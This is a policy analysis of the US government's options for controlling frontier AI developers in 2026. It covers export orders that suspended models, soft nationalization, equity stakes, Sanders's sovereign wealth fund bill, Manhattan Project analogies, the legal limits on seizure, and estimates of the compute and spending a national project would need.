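At the government's request, OpenAI limited the June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step. It may have judged that the government would send it a letter too if it refused.

The episode showed that Washington can take a frontier model off the market within hours. But there was no published standard for which flaws justify a shutdown, so Anthropic and its competitors could not predict one, and customers and allied governments could not plan for one. The order also left the weights intact. Anthropic's American staff could still use them, and the order did not stop the company from training a more capable successor.

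### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, at 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), allows the department to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in every country.

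A more basic difficulty is that export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and a person who uses Fable 5 never receives the model. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that power.

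The department's best answer is probably that access can pass on some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably would not persuade a court. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States already exempt finished software in machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. According to the essay, access to the weights themselves probably would count as a release, so the department has a stronger legal case for stopping a company from handing over its weights than for restricting ordinary use.

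Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. In that case, officials would still be free to send a similar letter to another developer.

### Soft nationalization

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng, 2024), a paper from the research organization Convergence Analysis, anticipated this kind of government involvement. It argues that it is unrealistic to expect Washington to take control of AI through a new Manhattan Project, because the industry is too large and has too much private money in it. The paper expects officials to add one partial measure after another as security concerns grow, until the line between regulation and nationalization becomes hazy. They would take full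 ownership only as a last resort. The paper forecasts this outcome but does not recommend it.

Much of this fits what happened in 2026. Officials took separate measures to influence who could use the most capable models, and none of these measures required the government to own anything. Anthropic's promises also remained in effect after the export controls ended.

The forecast of steadily growing control fits events less well. The Commerce Department dropped its restrictions after 18 days, and Lin struck down much of the Pentagon's campaign. A year earlier, the same administration had abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have controlled exports of model weights. Partial measures add up to control only if someone coordinates them, and agencies worked against one another. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, the White House was discussing with Anthropic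 how to cooperate on an earlier Mythos model, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use that model.

None of the measures let officials choose what Anthropic trained next, though the government may not mind that limit. A reply to a reader's comment on *Soft Nationalization* suggests that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, and that owning a developer is different from controlling it. If the aim is to keep cyber capabilities from adversaries, power over access may be enough. To direct the research or stop a dangerous training run, the government would need powers that it did not use in any of these cases.

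### Punishment and speed

Officials who can act against one company in private and without published criteria can also use that power to punish a company they dislike. Lin found that officials did this in the Pentagon dispute. The president had publicly threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out, and Hegseth had accused it of arrogance.

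The evidence that the June letter was meant to punish Anthropic is weaker. Just Security noted speculation that the administration was targeting the company again, since it was unclear why only Anthropic had received an order. But the complaint came from another company's researchers, the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, and the controls ended soon after Anthropic changed its safeguards. Outsiders could have had trouble telling an honest security decision from a vindictive one. Other developers may therefore become more careful about criticizing the government, even if officials never intend to punish them.

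Defenders of discretionary orders can reply that legislation is too slow. The government acted three days after Fable 5's public release, while the bill on remote access was still pending in Congress. Just Security observed that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no alternative to one-off directives. In the Pentagon case, the government's lawyer similarly told the appeals court that the department had chosen the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

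This argument is much stronger for June than for February. If a public model really can help attackers break into computer systems, a delay of a few weeks could be harmful. The Pentagon, by contrast, gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and it could have stopped buying from Anthropic without calling the company a security risk.

Even in June, urgency justified only the first order. The letter applied "until further notice" and set no expiry date or deadline for giving Anthropic written reasons. A statute could let officials act within hours and still require an expiry date and a deadline for written reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening it switched the models off, Anthropic itself asked for a legal process to block unsafe deployments.

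## Taking ownership: minority stakes, public ownership and a state-run project

In the disputes of 2026, officials excluded a supplier and took two models off the market, but they never chose what Anthropic would train next. An owner with enough votes can make that choice, because shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, who decides which models to build. The government's influence would depend on what kind of shares it held and how many.

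### What each form of ownership controls

Non-voting shares bring only money. The holder receives dividends, if the company pays any, and gains or loses as the share price moves.

Voting shares also let the holder help elect directors and approve mergers. Many technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes, so another investor's percentage of the company may overstate its influence. A shareholder can also agree in advance how it will vote. The US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and became its largest shareholder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026). It used money left over from an earlier grant program, so it didn't need new funds from Congress. Under the terms Intel announced, the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

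A golden share is a special share that carries a veto over specified decisions. The US government received one when Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025. The president can use it to block decisions such as moving the company's headquarters out of Pittsburgh or shifting production abroad, but it pays no dividends. In terms of control, the Intel deal is close to the opposite, since the government has a large investment there but little say. Masnick (2026), in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism*, treats the two deals as examples of the same policy.

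A golden share could give the government a veto over an AI company's model releases, training runs above a certain size and transfers of weights abroad, without the government having to buy the company. The government could not use the veto to make the company do something, such as spend more on safety research.

A government with a majority of the votes could normally elect the whole board, which chooses the management. The directors would still have legal duties to the remaining private shareholders, who could sue if the government ran the company at their expense. Some developers have given control of the board to another body. Anthropic, for example, has issued special shares to a trust that can elect most of its directors, so a buyer of ordinary shares would have to change that arrangement before controlling the board.

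Seizing a company removes its private shareholders altogether. The government would get the weights, the research records and any hardware the company owns. Seizing OpenAI would not give the government the chips at Abilene, which belong to Oracle. Researchers at any seized company could also resign.

The government could also start a new public project and leave the existing companies alone. It would control the project completely from the start, but would have to compete with those companies for researchers and chips.

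### Trump, Altman and the talks about stakes

The Trump administration was already taking stakes in other industries when it turned to AI. By July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations had counted 30 announced federal equity deals worth $26.7 billion. Several departments negotiated them, and no single office was in charge.

On June 5 President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said of the public (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, came out against government stakes the same day (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

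The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported on July 2 that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of its shares. Sam Altman, its chief executive, argued that a financial stake was the best way for the public to share in the gains from AI, and suggested that other developers do the same. Sebastian Mallaby, who co-hosts the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, raised the possibility that OpenAI instead wanted Trump's friendship or government contracts.

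Accounts differ on Anthropic's talks with the government. In June, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cited reports that officials had held preliminary discussions with OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because the June reports also covered ways of sharing profits. Anthropic does not oppose public investment in principle and has proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Such a fund could buy shares on the open market like any other investor.

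Neither company had announced an agreement with the government by early December 2026. Most public reporting on the talks dates from June and July.

### What 5% of OpenAI would bring

OpenAI raised $122 billion in the spring of 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). At that price, a 5% stake is worth $42.6 billion. According to PitchBook (2026), Altman was unwilling to list OpenAI for less than $1 trillion, even if that meant waiting until 2027. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its last reported funding round, and in August some of its investors expected it to list in October at $2 trillion or more, as Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune.

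| Valuation | Value of a 5% stake | Per American (340 million people) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spring funding round: $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 |
| OpenAI, target for a listing: $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 |
| Anthropic, last reported funding round: $965 billion | $48.3 billion | $142 |
| Anthropic, investors' hopes for a listing: $2 trillion | $100 billion | $294 |

The last column shows what each person would get if the government sold the whole stake at once. If it kept the OpenAI shares and somehow paid out 5% of their value each year, each person would get about $6 a year.

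The stake would also shrink whenever OpenAI sold new shares. Investors in the spring round were due to receive about 14% of the company ($122 billion divided by $852 billion), so an earlier shareholder with 5% would have ended up with about 4.3%. The government could negotiate protection against this, but the other shareholders' stakes would then shrink more.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government little influence, even if the shares carried ordinary votes. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in the spring round alone, which would buy 5.9% at that valuation. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has appointed the directors since the company's restructuring in October 2025, so the government would have no seat on the board unless it negotiated one.

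The 5% stake would give the government the unusual right to sue OpenAI's directors if they neglected their duty to balance profit against a stated public purpose. The directors have this duty because OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law lets shareholders with at least 2% sue to enforce it. But the law gives directors wide discretion, and a lawsuit would probably take too long to stop a release.

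A stake also gives the government a reason to be lenient with the company. If an order like the one Anthropic received in June cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the public would lose more than $4 billion on paper.

### Sanders's plan for half the industry

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own far more. On June 18 he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. It would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). Companies with other large businesses would have to separate them from their AI work, so that the public would own shares only in the AI business.

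A fund in the Treasury would hold the stock, and seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate each commissioner from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The American Action Forum, a think tank, notes that the commissioners would exercise all the voting rights and that the bill would override company rules that normally require boards or shareholders to approve new shares.

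To give the fund half of its shares, a company would have to issue as many new shares as already exist. With exactly half the votes, the commissioners could block any proposal that needs a majority, but they could not pass one if every private shareholder voted against it. In practice, some of those shareholders would probably side with the commissioners or not vote. Sanders also called for equal representation on each company's board in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the op-ed that announced the plan.

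The commission would own half of each major US developer, so it could press them all to slow down together. A developer that slowed down alone would fall behind the others. Sanders says one purpose of the bill is to make it possible to slow AI down. This could also weaken competition, since the companies would all have the same largest owner.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. That would take $350 billion a year, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. Sanders replied that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought. This is true of the purchase price, but it does not explain where the dividend would come from. If the companies paid none, the fund would have to sell shares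 to raise the cash, losing votes with each sale.

Roll Call wrote in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### Two plans that invoke the Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that by 2026 or 2027 people in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He argued that a startup could not keep its secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that no chief executive should have private command of something as powerful as superintelligence. Officials would therefore direct a merged team of the best researchers, though he did not expect government to be especially good at the work. Once the most dangerous period was over, private companies would turn the technology into civilian products, as they had done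 with nuclear power.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation refers to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, but it would leave the models with the companies. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a DX rating, the higher of the two priority levels under the Defense Production Act. A chipmaker must fill a DX-rated order before any other order, including ordinary military ones. The rating would help the chosen developers get hardware but would not determine what they train.

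The US government had not announced a project like Aschenbrenner's by early December 2026. A South China Morning Post commentary on the Genesis Mission argued that the comparison with the 1940s was misleading because the United States had gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". Altman has mused that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But Futurism also quoted him as saying that nationalization did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory".

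### Who built the atomic bomb

In 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took charge of building the atomic bomb, and Brigadier General Leslie Groves commanded the project from September. He reported to the secretary of war and a small committee and had wide authority over sites, suppliers and secrecy.

Companies and universities did most of the work under contract. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer was the scientific director. The Army had first planned to make the Los Alamos scientists officers, but they remained civilians after some of the physicists it wanted to recruit objected.

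A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the nuclear weapons program from the Army in 1947 and kept the contractors. At the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, the government still sets the mission and pays for the work, while contractors hire and manage the staff. When a new contractor took over Los Alamos in 2018, most employees kept their jobs.

A nationalized AI developer could work the same way. The government would own the data centers and model weights and decide what to train and release. A company formed from one or more of today's developers would employ the researchers, so their salaries would not have to fit the federal pay scale, which stops at about $200,000 for most civil servants. Few of the people working on the models would need to change employers.

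The main weakness of this arrangement is that the government would depend on its contractor's staff. It could replace the company that managed them, but it would struggle to find another few hundred people who can train a frontier model. If the staff disagreed with an order and threatened to leave together, officials might have to give way.

### What the law requires before a seizure

President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike. His commerce secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills, now on behalf of the United States. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him this power. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a remedy for strikes.

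A president who wanted to seize OpenAI would therefore need a statute. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should use an existing one, the Defense Production Act, to take the AI companies without paying their owners. The original 1950 act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953. The remaining priority-order powers do not let the government take a company.

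An older conscription law may be more useful to the government. A section of the Military Selective Service Act lets the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses a military order for "articles or materials". Congress wrote the section in 1948 with factories in mind. It applies only to goods that Congress has approved exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program, and a court might well decide that a model with hundreds of millions of civilian users does not qualify.

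Even if Congress passed a new statute, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation, which courts usually set at market value. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $1.8 trillion at their last reported funding rounds. The price would be much lower after a crash, which is when Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) Nationalization would then be affordable, but the government would have to wait for the companies to fail, and the danger that worries Ackerman comes from their success.

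Senator Sanders would make the transfer a tax so that the government would not owe compensation. Opponents would probably cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that the government must pay raisin growers for the raisins it required them to hand over. Supporters could answer that Congress has broad power to tax corporations, and that the raisin program was not a tax. Courts have not yet decided whether a tax paid in shares requires compensation.

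### The arguments over public ownership

Developers trained their models on the books, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without asking or paying them, so Sanders argues that fairness gives the public a claim on the profits. He compares AI to Norway's oil, whose revenue built a national fund now worth more than $2 trillion. But the Norwegian state already owned the oil, and its fund invests in thousands of companies around the world. Sanders's fund would hold shares in a single industry, so it would lose value whenever that industry did.

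Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict enormous job losses can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), also in Jacobin, counters that employers want AI because it makes labor cheaper, and that it would do so whoever owned the shares. The commissioners could in theory direct the companies toward other products, but would also be under pressure to pay the promised dividend.

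Ackerman is more concerned with danger. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and considers its ownership a question of sovereignty. He cites a federal bill that Anthropic drafted. By his description, regulators would block a model under the bill only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. He sees this as permission for a model to kill or injure up to 50 people at a time. He also distrusts the labs' executives and points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud.

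But the new owner would be the same government that a federal judge found had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In February, Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans because it owned the model. Managers of a state-owned developer would have found it much harder to refuse. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI, but only if they learn about the misuse, which wartime secrecy could prevent. Ackerman's argument is therefore much stronger for a public owner with independent commissioners and open records than for one inside the Pentagon.

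Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both outright government ownership, which he calls hard nationalization, and equity stakes or profit sharing, which he calls soft nationalization. He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which many companies try different ideas and customers find out which ones work. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support, and he expects them to choose on political grounds. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

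One answer to Thierer is that very few companies can afford to train frontier models, so there is less competition to protect than in most markets. Another is that officials favored some companies over others in 2026 without owning any of them. But his alternatives would achieve much of what supporters of ownership want. A tax can raise money for the public, and a law can let regulators stop a dangerous release. A government needs full ownership mainly if it wants to choose what the developer builds.

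### Rebecca Gibbons on nuclear analogies

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Manhattan Project comparison can make a state-run project seem like the natural choice. But a nuclear weapon does its damage when a leader orders its use, whereas the harm from an AI model comes after its public release, from users whom the company does not command. Putting the developer under military control would settle who gives the orders, but officials would still have to decide who may use the model and for what.

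A related criticism, published in Lawfare, is that the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build one weapon, while the United States needs to lead in a wide range of uses for AI. The essay presents the Apollo program as a better model. Apollo was public and civilian, cost a similar share of national income, and produced technology with both military and civilian uses.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, argues that nuclear precedents can inform AI policy on particular problems, even though the two technologies differ substantially. The contractor-operated laboratory is a good example, because the government can own the laboratory while a contractor employs its staff, whether the work is on nuclear weapons or AI models.

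Gibbons also finds the comparison helpful in one respect: the US president alone can order a nuclear launch, much as the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a dangerous model. Nationalization could simply transfer the release decision to the president. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. The statute creating a state-run AI project could likewise require a second official, outside the president's chain of command, to approve each release.

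## Matching the companies' money, computing power and speed

A state-run project would need money, chips, electricity and researchers on the scale that the leading companies already have. The US government could probably get electricity faster than the companies, and it could combine chips that several of them now use separately. It would have a much harder time outspending the companies, or hiring and making decisions as quickly as they do.

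### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate for Epoch AI how large a training run a national project could carry out. In their scenario, the government starts the project, pools the private sector's chips and spends as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year today, and NASA's spending during Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho assume ample political support but neither predict nor recommend such a project.

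Their first calculation spends the Apollo amount every year for three years. It assumes that:

- Hardware takes 80% of the money.
- A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and each later year's chips do 30% more per dollar.
- The project trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast.
- The run lasts 100 days and uses 40% of the chips' peak speed.

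The result is a run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Berg and Ho then used a second method, extending the trend in Nvidia's US sales, which gave them hardware equal to 27 million H100s and a run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the two and is about 500 times the largest run known at the time. At the H100's 8-bit speed and 40% use, 27 million H100s would do about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, which is closer to the headline figure than to the 3 × 10^29 they reported for the second method.

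Berg and Ho thought a project could reach this size about two years ahead of schedule, but the lead may be shorter. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, companies would close the 500-fold gap by about spring 2029, roughly a year and a half after the project.

The estimate dates from July 2025 and assumes three years of spending. The government had not started such a project by December 2026, so the end of 2027 is now realistic only if the government takes over chips and data centers that companies already have. A single site for 27 million H100s would be 18 times as large as the biggest known AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Berg and Ho list other reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, a surge in demand could raise their price, and developers need time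 for trial runs before a much larger one.

### What $122 billion buys

A simpler calculation assumes that the Manhattan Project's share of GDP is spent once, entirely on H100s. Multiplying the money by the speed per dollar gives the chips' peak speed. If the chips run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run totals about 9 × 10^27 FLOP.

This is about a thirteenth of Berg and Ho's first result. They assume a project that spends twice as much per year, buys chips over three years as they improve and uses faster arithmetic, though it also sets aside a fifth of the money for other costs.

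But a project could not spend its whole budget on chips, and it would no longer buy H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database puts the cost of a site at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. In late 2025, Nvidia's newer GB300 chip gave 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, according to Epoch AI.

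| Step | All on H100s | GB300s, with buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $122 billion | $122 billion |
| Share for servers and networking | $122 billion | $83 billion |
| Peak speed per dollar (16-bit) | 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s | 5.1 × 10^10 FLOP/s |
| Total peak speed | 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Speed at 40% use | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| 100-day run | 9 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP |

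Better chips more than make up for the cost of the buildings, so the run is about 60% larger. In 8-bit arithmetic it would be about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. These figures are probably a little high, because the 2.33 ratio compares theoretical peak speeds and the prices of chips alone, and the gain may be smaller for complete servers in training. New gas plants would cost perhaps another $4 billion, at the cost per gigawatt that Berg and Ho's figures imply.

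A project would also need chips for experiments and other research, so it could not keep them all on one training run for long. OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for such work instead of final training runs. A gigawatt of equipment also costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, according to Epoch AI, mostly because the servers need replacing after a few years. The $122 billion would buy 3.2 gigawatts, which would cost about $27 billion a year.

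### What the companies already spend

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates from company results that capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, the four companies spend $122 billion in less than eight weeks. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026. Amazon's share alone is about $220 billion, close to Apollo's $244 billion.

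Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the companies' capital spending at $241 billion for 2024, $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, and forecasts $1.1 trillion for 2027. The totals include foreign data centers and things that have little to do with AI. For example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

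In its November 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI (2025) projected that investment in AI data centers could pass $300 billion by the end of that year, about 1% of US GDP and more than the Apollo program's share at its peak. It is unclear from the newsletter whether this was one year's spending or the total so far. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counted only AI-related investment inside the United States. This came to about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, the same as Apollo's peak. Companies had therefore matched Apollo's peak share of GDP by early 2026, and may have passed it in 2025.

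Congress could outspend the companies, but their $730 billion is about four-fifths of what the US government spends on defense in a year. Congress has balked at even the $1.2 billion requested for the Energy Department's AI office.

### Pooling the chips that exist

Even if Congress provided the money, the government could not quickly buy many more chips than the industry already plans to make. The Federal Reserve (2026) said high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, was becoming a binding constraint. At the end of September, Google alone had committed to $924 billion in future purchases of infrastructure capacity, inventory and energy. The government could use a priority order to get chips before Google, but Google would then get fewer and the country's total would barely change.

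A new project would also start with less computing power than the leading companies. With $122 billion it could build about 4 gigawatts of data centers, counting cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI expected to pay only about $50 billion for its computing that year, because it rents most of its chips and spreads their cost over several years.

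The government could do much better by combining what the developers already use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, measured in H100s:

| Developer | Computing power in use (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |
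| All five together | 6,127,000 |

Together the companies had about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. If the computing power used in training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, that gain equals about nine months of growth. Berg and Ho similarly expected that pooling would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year, even if the government did nothing else.

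Combining the five leading developers' chips would increase a project's computing power only once. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's supply roughly tripled in 2025, so its share was growing. A project that already had all five developers' chips could take more from cloud companies, since the five used less than half of the world's supply. After that, its computing power could grow only as fast as factories made new chips.

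Most of the pooled chips are already in use. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve its users, and cloud companies rent chips to hospitals, banks and thousands of other customers. Officials would have to decide which services to shrink. Even the largest site, Colossus 2, has the equivalent of only 1.5 million H100s, so a run that used the whole pool would have to link data centers in different states. Google's and Amazon's own chips also need different software from Nvidia's. A pooled project would therefore gain more from running separate experiments at each site than from one enormous training run. Putting all the chips under one developer would also end the competition between labs.

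### What government could speed up

Government help would probably matter most for electricity. Berg and Ho calculated that their 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. But power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas generation in 2027, much of it for data centers, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to have its equipment orders filled first. Berg and Ho also suggested drawing on plants near existing data centers. Raising the planned supply at Abilene to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity.

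Government priority helped the Manhattan Project move quickly. Its AAA priority rating let it claim scarce materials ahead of other military programs. DuPont began building the first full-scale reactor at Hanford in October 1943 and started it in September 1944. An AI project on federal land could also avoid local zoning disputes, but its gas plants would generally still need air permits unless the president granted an exemption.

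Advance orders can help when suppliers are afraid to expand. In July 2020, under the vaccine program Operation Warp Speed, the US government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized its vaccine. Pfizer could manufacture at scale before it had the trial results, and regulators authorized the vaccine that December. A guaranteed order for memory chips could also encourage suppliers to expand, but a chip factory takes years to build, so the extra supply would come too late for an urgent project.

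Government can contribute less to the construction of data centers. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months was considered impressive for such a project. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the larger sites it tracked took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt.

### Procurement, pay and clearances

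Ordinary federal purchasing is much slower than this. The Pentagon asked for bids on a $10 billion cloud computing contract in July 2018 and chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021. It signed replacement contracts with four companies in December 2022, more than four years after first asking for bids. OpenAI went from releasing GPT-3 to planning Stargate in about the same length of time.

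Subsidies can be slow too. President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, with $39 billion for chip factories, in August 2022, but the Commerce Department did not complete its first large award, to TSMC, until November 2024. Stopgap budgets add another delay, because they generally bar agencies from starting new programs until Congress passes a full-year budget.

Officials can avoid some of this. Operation Warp Speed used flexible agreements like those of the Genesis Mission, and its leaders could approve contracts within weeks. Groves had similar freedom during the war. Congress would probably have to give the head of an AI project the same authority and several years of funding in advance. Otherwise a company that can order chips after one board meeting would keep its advantage.

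Pay is harder to fix. OpenAI recorded more than $2.3 billion in stock-based pay in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. If the company had 10,000 employees, that rate would average about $920,000 a year each, on top of salaries. The most sought-after researchers get far more.

A contractor-operated laboratory is free of the federal pay scale, but under many contracts federal rules cap how much of an employee's pay the contractor can charge to the government. The cap was $646,000 for 2024, though agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. The laboratory would also have no shares to offer. If the government bought a developer at market price, it would make many of the researchers rich just when it most needed them to keep working.

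Clearances would slow hiring further. In 2024 and 2025 a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average, and people without US citizenship generally cannot get one. Leading developers employ many foreign researchers, so a project that required full clearances from the first day would begin with only part of its staff. Temporary clearances could shorten the wait for Americans. For foreign researchers, officials would have to grant exceptions, speed up citizenship or keep some of the work unclassified.

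### Whether private finance can last

All these comparisons assume that companies keep spending. By fall 2026 some of them were spending more cash than their operations brought in. Epoch AI found that capital spending by five large technology companies was growing about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing only 23%. 王 (2026) reported in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that in the third quarter Amazon spent $33.5 billion more than its operations brought in, Alphabet (Google's parent) $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, partly because suppliers delivered data center capacity late.

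The companies are not necessarily in danger. All five in Epoch AI's analysis were profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life, while the buyer pays at once. Over the 12 months to September, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The companies can also raise money from investors. The Decoder reported that Alphabet had already sold $85 billion in shares. The rating agency S&P expects six large AI spenders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

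The developers themselves are financially weaker. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second. Revenue rose faster, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.51 to $1.09.

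Losses can differ from cash spent, and OpenAI used up only $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter. It held more than $73 billion in cash and securities, enough to last almost five years at that rate. But Sacra, a company that researches private firms, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expects to use up $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. That averages $56 billion a year, which would exhaust the $73 billion in about 16 months. OpenAI therefore needs investors and lenders to keep supplying money for several years.

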